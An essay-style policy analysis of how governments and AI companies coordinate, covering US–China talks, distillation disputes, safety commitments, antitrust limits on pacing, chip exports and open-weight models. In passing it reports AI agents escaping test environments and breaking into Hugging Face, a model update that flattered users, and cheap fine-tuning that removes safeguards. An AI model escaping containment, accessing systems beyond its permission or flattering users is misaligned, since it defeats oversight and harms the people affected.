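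In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials, however, had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

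The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts are hard to check, because examining a finished model doesn't show how much of its ability came from another model's answers.

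This disagreement matters to whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have no newer American models to distill. They might catch up with American companies but would struggle to overtake them. If distillation is only one factor in their progress, they could keep advancing while American companies waited. An official who attributes most of China's progress to distillation therefore has less reason to fear that China would pull ahead during an American pause.

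American companies lose money and part of their lead when others copy their models cheaply, and Chinese companies gain by doing so. These interests are behind the argument, though accusations of theft on one side and appeals to normal practice on the other make it sound like one about values. Two democracies with the same interests could have a similar quarrel. The dispute added to distrust and may make American companies more reluctant to let Chinese experts test their models for safety, but it did not prevent the agreement in Washington two weeks later.

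### Do like-minded governments do better?

In February 2025, about sixty countries signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit in favour of AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. China, France, India and the European Union signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The declaration was not binding and few democracies would object to its general aims, so it should have been easy for them to agree on.

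The two governments seem to have refused for different reasons. A British spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes. A single revision might not have satisfied both governments, since Britain wanted a more specific text on some points and Vance was worried about too much regulation.

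The Council of Europe's AI convention is a fairer test of what governments with similar values can achieve. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union, and the convention is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Non-members such as the United States, Canada and Japan helped to negotiate it, but China did not take part.

Even this group disagreed about private companies. The United States wanted the treaty to focus on public bodies, while the EU wanted it to cover companies as well. The final rules apply to public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty also excludes national defence, so it leaves out much of what the United States and China have been discussing.

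Ten parties, including the United States, signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others signed later. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members, but it had none by its first anniversary.

Like-minded governments achieved more here than the United States and China have. They wrote a treaty that would legally bind its parties, with rules on privacy, discrimination and remedies for people harmed by AI systems. But their shared values did not settle how to treat companies and did not make ratification quick. They also chose a subject where they already agreed on a great deal.

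The San Francisco Declaration, an American initiative from November 2026, has a much more mixed membership. It aims to protect the supply chains behind AI, and its ten signatories include Japan and the United Kingdom as well as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two monarchies without elected national governments (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). 观察者网 reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that some EU members feared the declaration's rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission nevertheless expected to sign.

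China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The declaration's signatories seem to share strategic interests more than ideology. The declaration is also easy to sign because it sets out principles and working groups but no binding export rules.

### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on why

Parties may be able to agree without sharing values. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who helped with UNESCO's work on human rights in the 1940s, recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights, "on condition that no one asks us why". In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a general account of such "incompletely theorised agreements". For example, judges who disagree about what justice is can still agree on how to decide a case. In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh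 and colleagues applied the idea to AI, arguing that countries can cooperate on practical matters without agreeing on every principle behind them.

The Lima statement is probably the clearest example of agreement despite differing political values. In the United States, an elected president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In China, the Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces. A machine that launched missiles on its own would violate both arrangements, so each government can support human control without accepting anything about the other's political system.

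Parties can often make agreement possible by leaving out the part on which their values conflict. Suppose governments A and B consider requiring developers to test models before release. Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons is worth 3 to A and 2 to B. B also wants a test for political content, which is worth 3 to B and −5 to A.

| Rule | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
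| Weapons test only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Both tests | −2 | 5 | 3 |

A would reject a rule with both tests but accept one with the weapons test alone. B could offer A a side payment to accept both, but they would then have less total benefit to share than if they dropped the political test. Offering A concessions on other issues would not make the political test worth including either, because A cares more about avoiding it than B does about having it.

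Experts in the United States and China recommend a similar approach. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, says that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts rest on mutual interest rather than trust. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow subjects such as safety testing, joint exercises and incident reporting. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Preventing such a mistake would benefit both governments, whatever they think of each other's values.

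Most of the recent cases are weaker evidence than they first appear for the idea that governments can agree on a practice while leaving their reasons aside. In Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel but not on rules for when to use it, so they have not yet agreed on much of a practice. In Shenzhen, they may not have agreed to the same thing. The Paris declaration listed values that most governments could endorse but required little of anyone. Leaving reasons aside would not help in the distillation dispute, because one side wants the distilling to stop and the other gains from it.

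Parties that agree on a rule for different reasons may also have to negotiate again when a case comes up that the text doesn't cover, whereas parties with the same reasons will tend to extend the rule in the same way. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed in 1948 by 48 votes to none, but the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained. When governments tried to turn it into binding law, they disagreed about whether economic rights had the same status as political ones and ended up writing two separate treaties. AI changes quickly, so an agreement on it would face new cases more often than most.

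Such a case could soon arise under the Lima statement. If an AI system began advising leaders on whether an attack was under way, an American government concerned about the president's authority might ask whether the president could still overrule the system. A Chinese government concerned about the Party's control might ask who had built it and whether officers could use it to bypass the leadership. Both might still want a human to decide but disagree about which safeguards that requires.

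A narrow rule that describes an action precisely would leave fewer such cases. Caixin's commentary suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. One suitable requirement would be to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, since both governments have reasons to want this and testers can specify what counts as help. Governments could more easily agree to a duty to make models "trustworthy", but it would be much harder to meet.

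## What happens when companies and governments want different things?

When companies and governments want different things, an agreement tends to cover only what the least willing party accepts. For example, if the United States and China agreed to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons, companies would have to do most of the work, so each government could promise only what it could make its companies do. Agreements between companies are also limited by competition law and by what their rivals will accept.

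Suppose a government promises a rival state that its five leading companies will all observe a limit. If each company has an independent 90 per cent chance of complying voluntarily, the chance that all five comply is 59 per cent. A law that raised each company's chance to 99 per cent would raise the chance that all five comply to 95 per cent. The rival state therefore needs to know what the government can enforce as well as what it intends.

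Companies sometimes want stricter limits on AI than governments do. In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies asked for limits that the US government refused to impose. But Nvidia has wanted fewer limits on chip exports than the US government has, and in Europe Meta has rejected a code that most of its competitors accepted.

### Promises made in Seoul and Brussels

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made safety promises, and four more joined later. The group included the leading American developers, three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and companies from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level at which the company considered risks intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model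 if it could not keep the risks below that level.

The promises had some effect. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all Seoul signatories, but none of the three Chinese companies was among them. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text sets no penalty and names no arbiter, so nobody could settle the dispute.

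A company might not stop even when its own framework requires it to. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds firm promises in these frameworks to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without such safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

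Each company also sets its own thresholds, so none can be sure when the others would stop. Mengesha compares this to experiments on climate change in which players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file plans for particular emergencies. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

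The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show this in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code, August 2025 |
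|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed in full |
| xAI | Signed | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Signed | Refused |
| Zhipu | Signed | Not among the signatories |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright chapter an overreach. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta and xAI had both signed in Seoul, where signing committed them to less and no regulator was preparing to use the commitments.

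Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, which may still be too little to deter it. If a breach brought in €1 billion and the company had a one in four chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be €750 million. The Commission could make such a breach unprofitable by improving detection until that chance was above one in three.

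### Why companies that want restraint ask for a law

In September 2026, two months after the employees' letter, Amodei called for a slowdown. He was responding partly to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

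Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

By then Amodei had outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human control, by making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The last element would control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

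Amodei had long hoped that a good example would do much to get other companies to adopt safety practices. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. This may spread practices that attract staff, but it is less likely to persuade a company to delay a profitable model while its competitors release theirs.

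Any company is free to slow down on its own. In late September OpenAI paused training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can usually agree on narrow safety standards, but a joint decision to release products later resembles a cartel that limits output. Safety is a weak defence for such a decision. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable.

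Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers brought such a suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that a coordinated slowdown had reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar statements don't prove an agreement, but the suit may make chief executives more careful about what they say.

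The lawsuit shows how competition law can block restraint even among companies that all want it. In the assurance game described earlier, each company gains 2 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. Successful plaintiffs in a private antitrust case receive three times their losses. If a company expected to be liable for losses of 4, it would pay 12 if the plaintiffs won. At a 20 per cent chance of losing the case, it would pay 2.4 on average, more than it gains from restraint, so it would rather race. Without an agreement, each company could still announce its own restraint and hope that the other followed, but the plaintiffs in September used announcements of this kind as evidence.

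A law would avoid this problem because if Congress told each company how fast it could go, the companies would not need to agree with each other, and a competitor that wanted to go faster would have to obey too. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. The consumers who sued in September say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

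The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption is easier to abuse than a law because it would let the companies choose the terms of their slowdown, and it would not cover developers that declined to join. The business lobby had not settled the question by November, when contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law already leaves enough room for safety cooperation.

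### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry benefits itself by shaping the rules meant to restrain it. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had already suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which set off the September debate, was "orchestrated". Sacks gave no proof of this.

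In October, Sacks wrote that a bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

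A rough calculation supports Sacks on the threshold. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 6.9 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many startups can afford, and the price is likely to fall. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify the models that may pose the greatest risks. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold ten times higher and applies its strictest requirements only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Adding a revenue test like California's would address much of Sacks's objection while keeping the law.

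People who want strict regulation worry about capture too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, discussed Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators invited by a company have no such power. That is a strong objection to the voluntary version of Amodei's plan, and a reason to want the law he later proposed.

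Amodei made the suspicion easier to hold by writing that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' "commercial advantage". A leading company can more easily support a plan that requires it to give up little, whether or not its fears are sincere. Outsiders can't observe sincerity, so they can better judge the plan by its effects. As computing costs fall, a fixed computing threshold mainly burdens smaller companies. A limit on how fast AI can be used to build AI would restrict the companies closest to doing so, probably including Anthropic, though it could still preserve their lead.

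Some who share Amodei's fears find him too confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The US government has so far given the companies neither a law nor an exemption. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, describes lawmakers and White House officials who regard AI's leaders as a political liability, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. The White House accord of September was the administration's alternative. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

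- A company monitors its models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. This gives competitors an official reason to talk, but the accord cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act, because only Congress can do that.

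### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

The American government has been more willing to restrict the sale of chips abroad than the development of AI at home. In October 2022 it limited exports to China of chips used to train advanced AI models. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits. The government tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them. Nvidia's redesigns were legal, but they made the limits less effective than the government had hoped.

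The licence requirement of April 2025 cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in its next quarterly accounts, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell. When the administration let sales resume that summer, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. For the more powerful H200, the government's share was to be 25 per cent. This gave Washington a financial interest in sales it had blocked on security grounds.

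China's government then obstructed Nvidia's sales. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. After the US Commerce Department set out conditions for H200 sales in January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to let the chips in.

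| American policy | Nvidia | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell no advanced chips | Loses a large market | Slows Chinese AI, but helps Chinese chipmakers win customers | Slower AI for now, but a protected market for its own chips |
| Sell weaker chips | Keeps some sales | Keeps a lead and some Chinese dependence | A useful supply that delays independence |
| Sell the best chips | Sells the most | Gives up most of its advantage in computing power | Faster AI, but more dependence on a rival |

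No policy suits all three. Both governments also represent competing interests. Some American officials want to keep computing power from China, while others would rather have Chinese developers depend on American chips than on Huawei's. Chinese AI companies want the best chips available, but Chinese chipmakers benefit when those companies can't buy foreign ones.

American companies also disagree with each other. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Microsoft supported the bill, which would have helped it get chips, and Nvidia opposed it. Congress left the provision out of that year's defence law. A company that lobbied successfully against a unilateral restriction might also succeed in lobbying against a treaty that capped the number of chips.

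Chips would be an obvious thing for the United States to offer China in a deal, since Chinese companies want them. But if China broke the agreement, it could use the chips to race faster. In November Amodei proposed to seek Chinese cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His proposal avoids that risk but doesn't specify what China would get in return. It would also benefit Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would have fewer chips, but not Nvidia.

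### One company under several authorities

Officials responded to OpenAI in three different ways after the intrusion at Hugging Face. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Anthropic was included because its models had also reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino counts four such cases that Anthropic disclosed.

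The White House relied on the accord. The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. One clause of the accord, which follows the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the intrusions. Under the accord, companies whose executives dismiss such warnings would still be the first to check themselves.

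| Authority | Response | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawsuit | Whatever remedies a court orders |
| European Commission | Questions, then plans for formal investigations | Fines and limits on sales in the EU |
| White House | Voluntary accord | Nothing under the accord itself |

OpenAI has to satisfy each of these authorities separately. A court may ask whether the harm was foreseeable, while the Commission will ask whether the company followed the AI Act. Evidence that shows the Commission that OpenAI is being open could also help California prove its case, so the company's lawyers may advise it to reveal as little as possible. That would make it harder for governments to exchange information about accidents, as the United States and China have just agreed to try to do.

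Each authority's power is also uncertain. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. California faces opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026, as AGORA summarises it, proposes that federal law override them without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July. If it did so without adding duties of its own, companies would face a single, weaker American standard instead of several.

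This division makes American promises harder for a foreign government to interpret. The president can welcome an incident channel with China while a state sues the company involved and the federal government tries to limit what states may do. But California's lawsuit could also make an American promise more believable, because a company would face a penalty the president doesn't control.

### A company against its own government

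Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use the company's Claude models. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In later talks it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

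The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the company challenged each in a different court. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the measure "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in its continued use of Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

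Both sides have a serious argument. A military that depends on a supplier's permission could lose access to a system when it needs it, and voters didn't elect Anthropic to decide how the country defends itself. But "all lawful purposes" gives little protection where the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do, and a supplier is normally free to decide what it will sell. A government that punishes a company for setting conditions also warns other companies against doing the same.

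The dispute matters to coordination because a company's restraint does not bind its government. The Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI similar contracts in July 2025, so it had other suppliers to turn to. A Chinese official who read Anthropic's terms would learn what one company prefers, but little about what the American military might do. The understanding Bessent announced in Shenzhen, on human involvement in military decisions, is close to one of the limits Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon may accept such a limit as American policy, which it can interpret and change, but refuse it as a condition in a supplier's contract.

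### How much control does Beijing have?

Western debate often assumes that Chinese laboratories do what the government tells them. The evidence for this is thin in some areas but strongest for products offered to the public, because developers have to register many of their chatbots and submit them for security assessment before release. China's internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Companies that want to operate in China comply with these rules, including the political ones.

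The Chinese state also has a say in some companies from the inside. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops some of China's leading AI models. The fund also received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A single director can't outvote the others, but can learn about plans early and pass on the state's objections. It is not publicly known how often this happens.

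The Chinese government can intervene in travel and acquisitions as well as product purchases. It reportedly blocked purchases of Nvidia chips and, in 2025, advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The press reports of the chip orders and travel advice rely on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than published rules, but they suggest that officials can intervene quickly and without a public law.

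Government pressure doesn't always produce the result the government wants. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei chips in 2025. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia chips for training and released the model later than planned. The company seems to have tried to comply, but the Huawei chips weren't good enough.

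There is less sign of state control over frontier safety. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance with close ties to the state. Those commitments are voluntary, like the ones from Seoul. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published no Seoul framework by the end of 2025, more likely because Beijing didn't ask them to than because it was unable to make them.

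In role-playing games studied by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, facilitators found that nationalisation was easier in China and partnerships between government and companies were easier in the United States. Outside the games, the US government has also blocked sales, taken a share of Nvidia's revenue, barred a supplier from defence work and, in August 2025, acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. The two countries differ most clearly in how companies can respond. Anthropic sued the US government and won one of its two cases, while no leading Chinese laboratory is known to have sued its own government.

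Beijing could therefore probably act faster than Washington to enforce a rule on what its companies release or buy. But to enforce a limit on how quickly they train their next models, officials would have to know what happens inside the laboratories, and Beijing has not publicly tried to impose such a limit.

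## Can an agreement cover open-source AI?

An agreement can cover open-source AI before a model's release but hardly at all afterwards. Until the release, one developer controls the weights and can promise to test them or keep them private. Once the weights are public, anyone can hold a copy, and no signatory can guarantee what they will do with it. The agreement therefore has to bind every developer able to publish a dangerous model, because a single release would make such a model available to anyone.

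### Who could make a promise

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects across four continents and found five ways of running such a project. The last column below, on who could sign a safety agreement, follows from who controls each project's decisions and resources, though the study did not ask about this.

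| How the project works | Example | Who could commit it |
|---|---|---|
| One company leads | Meta's Llama | The company, until the release |
| One research institute leads | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, within the terms of its funding |
| Several institutes share the work | OpenGPT-X, a German-led consortium | The partners, acting together |
| A non-profit supports volunteers | EleutherAI | The non-profit, for its own tools and computers but not for the volunteers |
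| A company supports volunteers | BigScience | The sponsor and whoever lends the computers, until the release |

BigScience comes closest to the popular picture of open-source AI. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations helped build its model, BLOOM. But the company Hugging Face coordinated them, and they trained the model on a supercomputer supported by the French government. France could have made a safety test a condition of using the machine, and any volunteer project that needs a supercomputer depends on someone who can refuse access.

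A developer loses control of an open model after releasing it. Linåker and colleagues found that a few people with scarce skills and computing power do most of the early work, while almost anyone can join in later. For example, the technology company GoTo built a Javanese-language assistant from AI Singapore's SEA-LION model. AI Singapore can make promises about its next model, but it can't make them on behalf of everyone who adapts a model it has already released.

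The developers hardly mentioned responsible practice or safety in the interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing. This suggests that few projects have safety rules an agreement could build on, though it doesn't prove that the developers neglect safety, because the questions were about collaboration. However, several of the 14 projects make small models for particular languages, and the projects that would be hardest to sign up are seldom the ones an agreement would most need.

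Villagers who share a pasture can often restrain themselves because they know who belongs to the group and can punish those who take too much. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) follows Ostrom in distinguishing such a commons from open access, where nobody can exclude anyone. Published model weights are close to open access, but the computers and data used for training have owners who can set conditions, so the comparison with a shared pasture fits better before a release than after it.

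### What nobody can undo

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to explain why open models need their own safeguards.

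| What a developer may want to do after release | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | Can switch it off | Can remove the official download, but copies remain |
| Correct a fault | Can change it for everyone | Can publish a new version that users may ignore |
| Detect misuse | Can monitor requests | Cannot see what most users do |
| Block harmful answers | Can filter what goes in and out | Can supply a filter that users may switch off |
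| Exclude a user | Can close the account | Can forbid use in the licence, but has little power to enforce it |

Licences have already proved weak at restricting how open-source models are used. Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used it anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

Users can also remove safeguards that developers build into a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Thousands of text models now circulate in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious.

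Protections added earlier in a model's development are more durable. For example, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model knows less about it even if users remove the safeguards. In several experiments, this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering also does little to make a model refuse harmful requests, and it may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

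Developers can also attack their own model as a hostile user would, or give a limited group access before deciding whether to publish it. An agreement could require both. For models that are already public, Casper and colleagues mostly offer ways to trace where they spread and how people use them. Tracing would help governments understand the damage but not reverse it.

### When one release is enough

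Suppose ten developers could publish the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 36 per cent. If the ten developers face the decision once a year for three years, the chance that they all hold back every time is 21 per cent.

In practice, developers' decisions are linked. A frightening test result or a new law could persuade many of them to hold back at once, which makes universal restraint more likely than the calculation suggests. Competition has the opposite effect, because if nine developers hold back, the tenth gains more users and attention by publishing. In the table, each developer's chance of holding back stays at 95 per cent, and only the relationship between their decisions changes.

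| Relation between decisions | All 10 hold back | All 20 hold back |
|---|---|---|
| All decide alike | 95% | 95% |
| Each decides independently | 60% | 36% |
| No two ever release in the same case | 50% | 0% |

Good intentions don't solve the problem, because when several people want the same good outcome and any of them can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse.

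For example, suppose that releasing a model would do a net harm of 1, and that each developer's estimate is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would mistake the release for a benefit 16 per cent of the time. If ten developers judge independently, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one makes this mistake, even though all ten want to do good.

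Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each developer defers to what the group would decide. The developers could share their evidence or vote. In the example, requiring six of the ten to agree would reduce the chance of a harmful release to about 0.2 per cent. If the developers couldn't communicate, each could require a higher expected benefit before releasing. A threshold of about 1.1 would bring the group's risk back down to 16 per cent, the same as a single developer's.

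Giving every developer a veto would be too cautious. If the release had a net benefit of 1, all ten developers would recognise it as beneficial only 18 per cent of the time. The principle also assumes that the developers share an aim. A company that profits from publishing has no reason to defer to rivals that don't, so a binding rule or compensation would be needed to make it do so.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. Six months later, two computer science graduates published their own version. OpenAI released the original that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The case shows that one developer's restraint can achieve little, and that developers can overestimate a danger. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company is still free to publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

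### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years on most estimates. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, based on research from 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. These figures predate the leading open models of 2026, and the gap varies by ability. British and American government testers rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

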